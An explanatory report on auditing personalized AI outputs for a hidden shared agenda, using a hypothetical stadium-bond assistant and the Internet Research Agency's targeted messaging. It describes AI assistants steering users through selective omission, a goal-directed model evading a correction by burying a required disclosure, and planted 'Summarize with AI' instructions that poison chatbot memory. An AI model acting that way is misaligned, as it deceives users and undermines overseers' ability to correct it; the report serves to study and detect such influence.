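# Auditing Personalized AI Outputs for a Hidden Common Agenda Across Audiences

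## Tailored messages and the goal they may share

Many AI systems adapt their output to the person using them. A chatbot may draw on what a user typed last month, and a social media feed favours posts like the ones a user has lingered over. This is mostly a convenience, but it also means that one system can give each group of people a different account of the same matter, with every account favouring the same outcome. In an audit for a hidden common agenda, the auditor compares the outputs that different groups received to find out whether this has happened and whether somebody's goal explains it.

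Suppose a city will vote on a bond to pay for a stadium. A bond is a loan from investors, which the city repays with interest, usually out of taxes. Residents ask the same AI assistant about the bond. Retirees get an answer about property values, parents get one about the youth pitches in the plan, and shop owners get one about match-day trade. Every statement in these answers is true, and each answer deals with something its readers care about, but none of them covers the cost.

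The retiree, the parent and the shop owner could each check their answer line by line and find no mistake. Oddly, though, all three answers have the same gap, and no resident can notice this because each has read only one answer. The gap may mean very little. Perhaps the assistant covered only what each person seemed to be interested in. The example is deliberately mild. It contains no lie or contradiction, and it leaves open whether anyone wanted the bond to pass.

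A *segment* is a group of users to whom a system gives similarly tailored content, so the example has three segments. The *surface message* is what one user reads, taken by itself. Segments can form through ordinary personalization, without anyone defining them in advance.

### How the output comes to differ

A chatbot runs on a language model, which generates text from the text it receives. The user's question is only part of that input. Other software may first add standing instructions from the companies behind the product, notes about the user, and the conversation so far. Two residents who type the same question about the bond can therefore get different answers from the same model, without anyone having to write a separate version for retirees.

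Users write some of the notes themselves, in profile fields. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a field for "custom instructions", which apply in every conversation. The product collects other notes automatically. Its memory feature can use past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI explains in a companion page that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it adds custom instructions. When the feature launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled a picture of each user from their chat history, and in 2026 the company rebuilt memory on top of that process, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.

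The same announcement includes pairs of answers to the same question, one with memory and one without. In one pair, the user wants to plan a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT proposed the waterfront, the food markets, and either the botanic gardens or a beach island. With notes that the user likes wildlife photography and dislikes cramped seating, it proposed a day at the wildlife parks, advised against the beach island and ranked the food markets last. Both plans are reasonable, and they differ mainly in which sights they include. Selecting by interest is helpful for a holiday. In the bond example, it could produce all three answers, each omitting the cost because no segment had ever shown an interest in municipal debt.

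Users need not have stated anything about themselves. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, describe "implicit personalization", in which a model infers traits such as age, income or education from a person's wording and subject matter and adjusts its answers to fit. Users may not know that this is going on. A resident who mentions a pension and grandchildren has given away enough. (How far ChatGPT's answers really shift with such cues is a matter of measurement, and a later section reports it.)

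The remaining ingredient comes from the *operator*, the organization that deploys a model in a product and writes its standing instructions. An operator can be a bank, a newspaper or a city government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same term. OpenAI calls this party the "developer", but most people would take that to mean the company that built the model, which this report calls the *provider*.

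The operator of the city's assistant might have written only one line: "Show each resident what the stadium would do for them." The line names no segment, contains no falsehood, and doesn't mention cost. Combined with memory and inferred traits, it could still produce all three answers.

Unlike a chatbot, a feed tailors its output by ranking material that other people made. Advertising in ChatGPT works the same way. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses among eligible ads by their relevance to the current conversation and by what advertisers bid, and it can also use memory and past chats if the user has turned on ad personalization. A feed could treat the three segments just as the assistant does without writing anything, by giving retirees the article on house prices and parents the one on pitches.

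Companies offer all this as a benefit, and many users want it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the product should start from a middle position, and that if a user wants it to be conservative, "it should reflect you". The article that quotes him, *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), connects chatbot memory with the "filter bubble", an older complaint that search engines and social media mostly show people what agrees with their existing views. That complaint is about audiences drifting apart. The messages in the stadium case also differ, but any problem would lie in what they have in common.

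### Who could hold the goal

If a goal lies behind the three answers, someone or something must hold it. The holder may not be the *beneficiary*, the person or organisation whose interests the goal serves. For example, a construction firm would gain from the stadium even if it had no influence over the assistant.

The provider has the most influence over what the model says, since it trains the model and can place its own instructions above everyone else's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. It forbids the models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering, so failing to mention the price of a stadium could well qualify. It also rules out OpenAI's revenue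 as an objective for the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates a promise never to use the company's standing instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. An auditor can hold OpenAI to these promises, but they are weak evidence of what the models do, and OpenAI writes that its models do not yet fully meet the standards in the *Model Spec*.

In October 2026 OpenAI replaced the 2025 text with a revision organized around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision adds guidance on how the model should use memories and past conversations to understand what a user wants.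 In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the old version solid and judges the two similar in philosophy and in practice, so the earlier wording remains a fair guide.

These rules give operators considerable freedom. In one example from the 2025 Spec, an operator tells a shop's assistant not to mention other stores and to steer the conversation back to the shop's own goods. In another, the operator instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model plainly answers "No" and gives reasons. OpenAI considers this answer correct, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The company's usage policies prohibit some kinds of intentional deception, and the Spec is stricter about outside customization in ChatGPT itself, where users expect objectivity.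 Still, an operator with a stake in the stadium could easily adapt the affirmative-action example.

On paper, advertisers have less room to influence answers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It says that the ads run on systems separate from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter the model's answers, and that it does not currently accept political advertising. On this account, a construction firm could not buy influence over the answers about the bond, but it might try to influence them indirectly. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described companies that had planted instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, directing the user's chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. This could have happened without the provider or the operator knowing.

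A state can act through law. OpenAI's rule that localization must not override its main principles has an exception for legal compliance, though the company commits to being open about any significant changes it makes to a model's behaviour because of local laws. A state can also be the operator, as the city might well be here.

The goal could also come from the model itself, because training can instil behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Such a goal would be difficult for an auditor, because no written instruction would contain it and no employee could disclose it.

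### Who can see what

The user sees one message and little of what shaped it. ChatGPT may list "Sources" under a personalized reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and shared links to a conversation omit the list. So if the retiree sends the answer to a neighbour who runs a shop, the two can compare their texts but not the reasons they differ. Asking the assistant about its instructions may not help either, because under the 2025 Spec, the model should avoid hinting at hidden messages the user may not know about.

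An operator knows its own instructions and receives the model's outputs. It may not know what the provider has added above those instructions, or receive the hidden reasoning that some models generate before they answer. ChatGPT's advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks.

The provider can see the instructions, the stored notes, and the messages sent to every segment. If an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, most of this view passes to the operator. Whoever holds the records still has to compare them. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone reaches 1.2 billion people a week, and at that scale nobody will find three answers about one city's bond just by browsing the logs.

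Outside auditors usually have *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the system's internals. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu met this limit when they tried to give ChatGPT accounts a set of political opinions to remember. OpenAI does not disclose how ChatGPT chooses what to remember. They entered their statements up to ten times, and the system stored none of them. Longer discussions worked better, though in one case eleven prompts in favour of gun rights still produced no memory. An auditor who sets up an account for a fictional retiree therefore cannot assume that the system has registered the user as retired. A commentary in Lawfare notes that Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it writes for its own chatbot, while other labs keep theirs private. Publishing them makes part of the auditor's job easier, but it does not reveal the instructions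 an operator wrote.

### Slant, baseline and the question

To compare the three answers, an auditor needs a way to score them. *Slant* is how far an output favours one side of a question on a stated scale. Here, −1 means an answer is wholly against the bond, 0 means it gives both sides equal weight, and +1 means it is wholly in favour. Suppose independent readers give the retirees' answer +0.6, the parents' +0.5 and the shop owners' +0.7. (These numbers are invented.) All three answers favour the bond, but the auditor still needs a baseline to compare them with.

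The *baseline* is the set of outputs, or the outside standard, against which the auditor measures a tilt. One candidate is the answer the assistant gives to a stranger. ChatGPT allows something close to this with a temporary chat that uses neither memory nor custom instructions. If that answer scores +0.6, the three tailored answers, which also average +0.6, show no tilt against it. Another candidate is the city's official voter guide. If the guide gives benefits and costs equal weight and scores 0, the same tailored answers tilt by 0.6.

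The choice of baseline matters because an operator's instruction to talk up the stadium would also shape the answer given to the stranger. A baseline from inside the system can therefore cancel out the slant the auditor is looking for. An outside standard such as the voter guide avoids that problem, but somebody has to argue that it is fair. The next section separates the slant tailored to each segment from the slant that all the segments share.

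Even with a sensible baseline and a clear tilt, the three answers could have several explanations. The operator or the provider may have written an instruction that produced the tilt. The model may have learned in training to be positive about civic projects. Or the assistant may have matched each answer to its reader's interests and left out the cost all three times without anyone intending it. A *common agenda* is one goal that explains what a system says to all segments, even where the messages differ or conflict. It is a *hidden agenda* if nobody has told the users about it. Only some of these explanations involve a common agenda. What evidence would show that a single goal is behind the three messages?

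## Telling a hidden agenda from pandering, bias and honest advice

The score that the auditor gave each stadium answer can combine two kinds of slant. *Accommodation*, which some studies call pandering, is slant towards the views or interests of the segment receiving the output. *Shared tilt* is slant in the same direction across every segment, which the auditor measures against a stated baseline.

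The stadium answers contain very little accommodation. Their scores all lie within 0.1 of the average because the assistant adapted the topic to each reader but barely changed the slant. Accommodation is easier to see when segments disagree. Suppose an answer to football supporters scores +0.7 and an answer to members of a taxpayers' association scores +0.1, where the groups are the same size and the baseline is the city's voter guide, at 0. In the simplest calculation, the shared tilt is the average, +0.4, and the accommodation is the 0.3 by which each answer shifts from that average towards its readers' existing views. The taxpayers' answer looks almost neutral when read alone, while the supporters' answer looks like flattery.

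Both quantities describe the text, but a claim of a common agenda is about why the text came out as it did. An auditor can therefore measure the shared tilt perfectly and still be wrong about the agenda.

### What has to be true

A system has a hidden agenda only if one goal explains what it tells every audience segment, that goal helps cause the outputs, and nobody has told the users about it.

Almost any set of outputs fits some goal that a suspicious reader makes up afterwards. The stadium answers fit "pass the bond", but they also fit "keep residents cheerful" and "raise house prices". A proposed goal therefore explains the answers only if it is specific enough to rule out others. For example, if the goal is to pass the bond, the taxpayers' association should hear little about interest payments, even though that is what its members care about most.

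*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes a useful test, devised by Ward and colleagues, for whether an agent causes an outcome intentionally. It does if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative policy just as good in the agent's view. Suppose city officials had known that the bond would pass whatever residents read. If they would then have been equally content with an assistant that mentioned the cost, passing the bond was their reason for leaving it out. If they would still have preferred the same instruction because they think residents like short and relevant answers, passing the bond was not their reason.

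By Ward and colleagues' definition, someone can bring about an outcome on purpose only if they can influence it. A hidden agenda requires only that the goal shape the messages, even if they persuade nobody. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation partly by its foreseeable results, which favour the AI, its designers or a third party. That is a good reason to look at the construction firm, but the firm's gain is not enough to show a hidden agenda, because it gains from every favourable answer, including the honest ones.

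The word "goal" does not have to mean a conscious human intention. The philosopher Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people also ascribe goals to animals, automated systems and simple artefacts, in the sense that these have functions. The goal behind an agenda could be an official's wish, or it could be an objective that engineers built into a ranking system. (Whether this is too generous is a matter of dispute, which comes up below.)

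The remaining criterion is disclosure. Klenk asks what must be hidden for an influence to count as hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. For a hidden agenda, it is the intended outcome. A resident may know that the assistant personalizes its answers without knowing that anyone wants the bond to pass. A leaflet signed "Citizens for the Stadium" has no hidden agenda, however many advertising tricks it uses, because the signature reveals the intended outcome.

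Influence can be harmful even when it is disclosed. In one of Klenk's examples, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know what the agent is doing. Klenk also worries that defining manipulation as hidden influence makes victims responsible for protecting themselves by noticing it. That seems right as an objection to the definition, but this report uses "hidden" only to separate agendas that users don't know about from those they do.

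It isn't always clear whether an operator has adequately disclosed its agenda. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI commits itself to transparency in ChatGPT but only encourages other operators to do the same. A notice beside the answer that reads "The city supports this bond" would clearly disclose the goal, but a label that reads "personalized for you" would not. A sentence deep in the terms of service is a borderline case, so it makes sense for an auditor to report where the sentence appeared and let others judge.

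### Five lookalikes

Pandering is the easiest lookalike to tell from a hidden agenda, at least when it has no net direction. If supporters get an answer at +0.6 and taxpayers get one at −0.6, the shared tilt is zero and each group has heard its own opinion back. This mirroring involves no agenda about the bond, though it may well serve a commercial one, such as keeping subscribers. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) includes this sort of mirroring among ten categories of "hidden intention", its term for covert agendas in a model's outputs, and gives the goal as keeping users engaged. That term is broader than "hidden agenda" as defined here, because it applies to single outputs, includes habits such as excessive hedging, and covers behaviour that emerges from training without anyone planning it. The paper's annotators identified hidden intentions by reading outputs,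 which can show that a text looks like the work of an agenda but not that a goal produced it.

Optimization for engagement is harder to tell from a hidden agenda, because the system does have a goal. A system trained to maximize clicks or watching time may learn to influence people in ways that its designers never planned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so much time. If cheerful stories about stadiums hold attention better than stories about municipal debt, every segment's feed will lean towards the bond, and the single goal of engagement will explain the lean in all of them.

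But the feed's goal is attention. If attention were guaranteed, nothing in the system would favour a stadium story over a story about debt. An auditor who reports a hidden agenda must therefore say what the agenda is for. This feed has no hidden agenda about the bond, but it may have one about attention if its users don't know what the ranking is for.

Bias inherited from training data can produce a shared tilt with no goal behind it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, reports that models asked what a wedding looks like default to Western conventions. If a model gives that answer to every segment, the tilt is large and consistent, but the model learned it from text in which such weddings are common, and presumably no AI company set out to promote them. Similarly, a model trained on many optimistic press releases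 about civic projects could produce outputs that favor stadiums. If somebody chose the training data to produce the tilt, there would be a goal behind it, even though the outputs could be identical.

A feed can only rank what people have written. If the stadium's backers wrote 90 of the 100 available articles, a ranking system that ignores articles' positions on the bond will still show mostly favourable articles to everyone. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues think that ranking systems may have learned to promote angry posts and clickbait, but that supply and demand probably account for part of their spread. If uneven supply explains the slant, the slant isn't evidence of a hidden agenda in the feed, but the suppliers may still have one. For example, the construction firm may have paid for most of the 90 articles.

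Honest advice is the last thing that can be mistaken for a hidden agenda. If the bond is a good deal, an assistant that describes the evidence fairly will favour it in every segment. Honest advice can also be tailored, and Gârbacea argues that health communication must adapt to a patient's literacy and culture. Whether an audit finds a tilt therefore depends on the baseline. Honest advice about a one-sided question will always show a tilt when compared with a voter guide that gives both sides equal weight. Using a fair summary of the evidence as the baseline removes that tilt, but somebody has to write the summary, and the bond's opponents may not accept it.

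Using Klenk's framing, the auditor compares what the system told this user with what it would have told them if its purpose had been to reveal the relevant reasons. In the stadium case, the difference is that an adviser trying to give a retiree good reasons for or against a loan would mention what the loan costs.

### Common stance and common consequence

Tailored vaccination messages are a good test of these definitions. A health service tells older people about the risk of hospitalization, parents about missed school, and care workers about protecting the people they look after. Every message is true, and all of them serve a common agenda of getting more people vaccinated. The agenda is open because the health service puts its name on the messages and everybody knows its goal. It would be hidden if the service arranged for a supposedly neutral assistant to present the same messages as the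 assistant's own advice.

Suppose next that the service leaves the side effects out of every message but is as open about its agenda as before. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which a system conceals evidence about side effects to promote the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney does not want AI systems to do this even in a good cause. He proposes judging a message against what people would believe or choose if they had seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. By this standard, even a true message is deceptive if it moves people further from those beliefs, and manipulative if it moves them further from those choices. An auditor needs to report separately on whether the agenda is hidden and whether the messages are deceptive, because a service can deceive people while being open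 about its agenda, and one that hides its agenda might deceive nobody about the facts.

The side effects also show that an agenda can be visible only in what no segment is told. Choosing which true facts to include can be enough to steer people. As Carroll and colleagues put it, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes, all of them real. But every answer omits nearly everything, so an omission is evidence of a tilt only if the missing fact matters to the decision. Tarsney's standard, whether a reader with time and full information would have wanted the fact, helps to identify such omissions. The stadium's cost clearly meets this standard. If even the taxpayers' association was told nothing about the cost, it would be much less plausible that the assistant left it out simply because it was matching each answer to its reader's interests.

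The agendas so far have been *common in stance*, meaning that each pushes every segment towards the same side of a question. But a campaign that wants the bond to pass could send two different messages. It tells supporters that the stadium will be wonderful and that every vote counts. It tells opponents that the stadium is a terrible deal, but that the council will find a way to build it whatever the voters decide. On the −1 to +1 scale, the messages might score +0.8 and −0.8, so the shared tilt is zero and, by that measure, the campaign is pandering with no net direction.

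Yet both messages help the bond. Suppose there are 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents, and half of each group would ordinarily vote, which gives a tie at 500 each. If the messages raise turnout among supporters to 55% and lower it among opponents to 45%, the bond passes by 550 votes to 450 without anyone changing their mind about the stadium. These figures are invented, but Carroll and colleagues cite work on political microtargeting, in which campaigns tailor information to raise or depress voters' engagement. An agenda is *common in consequence* if the messages all help produce the same outcome, whichever side each of them takes. An agenda that is common in stance will usually be common in consequence too. The campaign's agenda is common only in consequence, so comparing the messages' slants on the bond would miss it.

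A source may want to divide the city rather than help either side win. It may tell the bond's supporters that the opponents despise working families, and tell the opponents that the supporters take bribes. The stances on the bond again cancel out, but both messages express contempt for the other side. An auditor who scored them for hostility instead of for their position on the bond would find a tilt in both. Researchers have described the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that posted to opposed American audiences, in similar terms.

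An engagement-driven feed might send the same two messages as the hostile source, since anger also holds attention. Ward and colleagues' test can in principle tell the two apart. If the division were guaranteed anyway, the hostile source would have no further reason to post, but the feed would continue because its objective is attention, which would still not be guaranteed.

An auditor who counts consequences, and has enough freedom to choose the outcome, can find one that any pair of messages serves. For example, contradictory advice about the bond might benefit the city's lawyers. Readers can check a claim about stance by scoring both messages, since they concern the same question. For a claim about consequences, the auditor has to name the outcome before looking at the messages and say how each is supposed to contribute to it, because otherwise nothing could show that the charge of a common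 agenda is wrong.

### Whether an agenda needs intent

The hardest case is a model with a stable tilt that nobody chose. For example, a model might speak well of stadiums to every segment in every city, although its makers didn't plan this and no operator asked for it. It is unclear whether this counts as a hidden agenda. Researchers have come closest to debating the question in work on manipulation, where they disagree about whether an AI system can manipulate people without intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still includes purpose in its definition of manipulation, which is deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason.

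Carroll and colleagues organize the debate around incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say that this implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the designers. They give an argument for and an argument against including intent in a definition of manipulation, but don't settle the question.

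They include intent because a definition without it would also cover accidents. Systems in training often try actions more or less at random. One of these actions might be covert, harmful and well rewarded, but it would be odd to call it manipulation if the system never repeated it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also use intent to separate purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation.

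There is a second argument, which I find stronger than the first.

A stronger argument is that, after the audit, a merely biased model will probably stay biased in the same way until someone corrects it, while a system with a goal may find another way to pursue it when someone blocks the first. If the provider makes the assistant mention the stadium's cost, the biased model will mention it, but the goal-directed one might do so only near the end of a long answer, where readers may miss it. Tarsney, who wants to keep intent out of the definition of deception, concedes in a footnote that a system which intends to deceive may do so in a wider range of circumstances. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic Deception*, argues more generally that purely behavioural definitions of AI deception have crucial shortcomings, and cites Tarsney's work as an example of the behavioural approach.

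Intent also matters for blame, but laws differ on whether they require it. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Where the law requires intent, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could impute it to an AI system from its designers, its product, its user or its foreseeable effects. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat artificial agency as consequential without granting AI systems personhood, and can keep humans responsible.

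The best argument against requiring intent focuses on the effects on the audience. Tarsney argues that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous regardless of what is going on inside it, which is also very hard to find out. Carroll and colleagues agree that intent is hard to establish, since the leading formal definitions are hard to apply without access to a system's objectives and its model of the world. Tarsney objects even to asking whether a system behaves *as if* it had intentions, arguing that this raises most of the same difficulties. Requiring intent would also excuse carelessness. A campaign might have a language model write thousands of individual text messages, some of them misleading, without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it.

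To apply Tarsney's alternative directly, researchers would compare people's beliefs before they read the outputs, after they read them, and after they have examined all the evidence at length. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and calls it unrealistic at scale.

Several writers have looked for a position in between. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) does not require intent, but it counts only manipulation that the system's objective rewards, which excludes mere error. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that manipulators aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Klenk goes further and requires no mental state. On his account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing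 reasons does not explain the choice of method. This covers the case of a website owner whose software tests many designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most, even if that design uses tricks. Klenk admits that his account may also make all generative AI manipulative, which would make it unhelpful.

For an auditor, much of this disagreement is about the label. Tarsney describes a system whose behaviour fits no coherent set of incentives and yet pushes its readers in a consistent direction. The model that speaks well of every stadium could be such a system. If its tilt misleads people, its makers should correct it, whether or not anybody intended it. But calling the tilt an agenda adds the claim that a goal produced it, and nothing in the case supports that claim, so the model's shared tilt is not a hidden agenda.

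That verdict could change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the company measures the tilt, finds that it pleases the cities that buy the product, and leaves it alone for that reason. Nobody chose the tilt originally, but the company now keeps it to protect sales, and would have been just as willing to correct it if the cities' business had been guaranteed. From then on the tilt serves an agenda, which is hidden if the company tells no one.

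## A documented case: Russian messages to opposed American audiences

The hostile source that tells each side of the stadium dispute to despise the other closely resembles a real case. From about 2013, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg organization with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans, including Black activists, gun-owning Texans and left-wing feminists. These personas disagreed about a great deal, and their readers could not easily tell that they were all run from one office.

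People wrote these messages without language models. According to DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, the agency trained more than a thousand employees and operated like a marketing firm. Its automated accounts mostly tweeted headlines. The staff also copied a lot, and many of their images were memes already popular with real Americans.

That study is one of two that the Senate Intelligence Committee requested from independent groups, both using data from Facebook, Twitter and Google. DiResta's group worked with the cybersecurity company New Knowledge. It extracted text from images, clustered similar ones, reviewed well over 100,000 memes by hand and mapped which accounts promoted one another. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues, a group from the University of Oxford and the analytics firm Graphika, wrote the other study, *The IRA, Social Media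 and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018*. They tracked post volume over time on each platform and inferred audience segments from the interests that the ads targeted. The committee published both studies in December 2018 with *New Reports Shed Light on Internet Research Agency's Social Media Tactics*, where it noted that the conclusions are the authors' own.

DiResta and colleagues counted 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 accounts, about 116,000 Instagram posts from 133 accounts, 61,500 Facebook posts on 81 pages, and 1,100 YouTube videos. Howard and colleagues counted 67,502 Facebook posts. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the material. The roughly 3,500 ads were a small part of that material. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one ad, according to *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of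 2016* (2020). The twenty most popular pages drew 99% of the engagement on Facebook.

### Three audiences

DiResta and colleagues sort the audiences into Black Americans, the political right and the political left. On some subjects the agency contradicted itself. Its right-wing pages mourned LaVoy Finicum, who died in 2016 during an armed occupation of federal land in Oregon, as a martyr murdered by the government. Its Blacktivist and United Muslims of America pages complained that federal officers would never have treated Black or Muslim occupiers so gently. One ad told Southern conservatives that their flag had nothing to do with racism, while another advertised a rally against Confederate heritage as a legacy of slavery and hatred.

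On other subjects, the same source gave the audiences different reasons for conclusions that suited it. DiResta and colleagues report the following figures and messages, paraphrased here.

| Audience | Facebook pages | Followers | Why the US should stay out of Syria | Message before the 2016 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 30 | 1.19 million | It has problems of its own, as in Flint, Michigan | Stay home, since neither candidate cares about you |
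| The right | 25 | 1.45 million | Leaving would stop the flood of refugees | Clinton may steal the election, so be ready to rebel |
| The left | 7 | 0.69 million | American air strikes make mothers and children suffer | Vote for somebody other than Clinton |

The Syria messages took the same stance with every audience, that America should leave, which was also the Russian government's position. The election messages mainly shared an intended effect. DiResta and colleagues think the agency wanted to make likely Trump voters angry enough to vote and everyone else too disillusioned to turn out for Clinton, like the stadium campaign that raises turnout on one side and lowers it on the other. An auditor who scored posts only for their support of Trump would have missed most of this, because the accounts aimed at Black Americans barely mentioned either candidate until the last few days before the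 election.

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, looked closely at a single dispute. They studied 2016 tweets about shootings that mentioned Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black Americans, or the rival slogans Blue Lives Matter and All Lives Matter. They mapped 22,020 accounts by who retweeted whom, and over 90% of the accounts fell into two clusters, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Twitter's list of IRA accounts matched 22 accounts in the left cluster and 7 in the right. (The list was incomplete, so these numbers don't show where the agency put more effort.)

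IRA accounts in the left-leaning cluster used a hashtag that calls all police officers bastards, while those in the right-leaning cluster called Black Lives Matter a hateful ideology. Their posts very rarely crossed from one cluster to the other, so few users would have seen both kinds of post. Both sets of accounts said that nobody should trust the mainstream media.

In one episode, an IRA account circulated clips that supposedly showed a New York police officer assaulting a Black teenager. Arif and colleagues suggest that the clips first stoked anger at the police on the left and then, once people had debunked them, hostility to Black Lives Matter on the right.

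The ads show how precisely the agency could choose its readers. In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) showed the 485 most prominent ads from before the election to 2,886 Americans in three surveys. One survey asked whether people would report an ad to the platform, another whether they approved of it, and the third whether it contained false claims. On about a fifth of the ads, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' answers was more than half the largest possible.

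The researchers then entered the agency's targeting instructions into Facebook's advertising tool, without running any ads, to see what sort of people each ad would have reached. The more an ad's audience leaned towards one ideology, the more respondents of that ideology approved of the ad, with correlations of 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives. Those respondents were also less willing to report the ad, though the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.15). If the pattern is real, the targeting partly protected the agency from complaints, because people who would have objected to an ad were less likely to see it.

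Users clicked on the ads about 10.8% of the time, compared with an industry average of 0.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign of very efficient targeting. It may be, but the benchmark comes from businesses such as shops and gyms, and people may click more readily on a post about police violence than on a gym membership offer.

### What gave the source away

According to New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report*, journalists and researchers had been finding the accounts piecemeal for years before the platforms handed over their data in late 2017. Adrian Chen described the agency in a 2015 article. American prosecutors charged 13 Russians in February 2018. In a further complaint that September, they quoted the agency's internal description of its work as "information warfare against the United States of America".

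The ad data also list the agency's spending in roubles, which is suspicious for a page aimed at Texan patriots. The currency suggests a link to Russia but doesn't identify the organization that bought the ads.

The account data came closer to that. Staff had registered most of the Twitter accounts through intermediary servers in the United States and Europe, which hid their location. But they registered a significant number from either a single internet address in Venezuela or the internet address of the IRA's own building. Some accounts that posed as local American news outlets had a Russian mobile carrier on record. Two YouTube channels with different names shared an e-mail address.

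Nearly all the research relies on the platforms' lists of accounts, and the platforms did not tell the researchers how they compiled those lists. DiResta and colleagues say they assumed the attributions were sound. They also report that Twitter seems to have listed a couple of real people's accounts by mistake and to have missed some of the agency's accounts at first.

The posts themselves were much weaker evidence of a common source. A borrowed meme looks the same on a Russian page as on an American one. The agency put its logos on the same image for different pages and sometimes repeated whole texts, but real activists copy one another too. Even less evidence linked the accounts aimed at opposed audiences, since Arif and colleagues saw no open interaction between the IRA accounts in one cluster and those in the other.

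Arif and colleagues had published an analysis of this Twitter conversation before they knew that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) was part of it. They recognized several of the accounts only when Twitter released its list of IRA accounts. At least one member of the team had retweeted an IRA persona, and so had Twitter's chief executive. Even with the list, the researchers doubted that some of the left-leaning accounts, whose values they shared, were fake. This wasn't a fair test of content analysis, because the original study wasn't looking for a covert operation, but the researchers were specialists who had read the material closely.

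Content alone would almost certainly not have identified the source. Syria was probably the best clue, since it is a little odd for a feminist account, a Black community page and a veterans' page to take the same position on a distant war. But an investigator would have had to pick those three out of millions of accounts, and plenty of real Americans opposed the war for each of the three reasons. Once other evidence had linked the accounts, investigators could use the posts to work out what the agency wanted.

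An auditor of the stadium assistant already knows that one system produced all three answers, so payment records and internet addresses would matter only for finding out who was behind its instructions. The auditor still has to identify the goal, and the IRA's goal is less settled than one might expect.

### Electing a candidate or dividing a country

According to the *Washington Post*'s summary of the Oxford study, quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Coverage* (2018), the agency tailored its material to help elect Trump and then worked even harder to support him in office. Howard and colleagues themselves say the aims were to polarize the public and interfere in elections. Arif and colleagues put more emphasis on division.

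The strongest evidence that the agency aimed at division is how little of its material concerned the election. DiResta and colleagues counted about 686,000 posts that focused on the election and 6.5 million that did not. By their figures, election posts made up about 10% of all posts and drew about 25% of all engagement. (They report 11% and 33% because they compare election posts with the other posts instead of the total.) The agency also kept posting after Trump had won, and its monthly average on Instagram rose from 2,611 posts in 2016 to 5,956 in 2017. Ward and colleagues' test considers what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed, and the election result came close to meeting that condition. The continued posting therefore counts against a Trump victory as the only goal, although a wish to support the new president could explain some of it.

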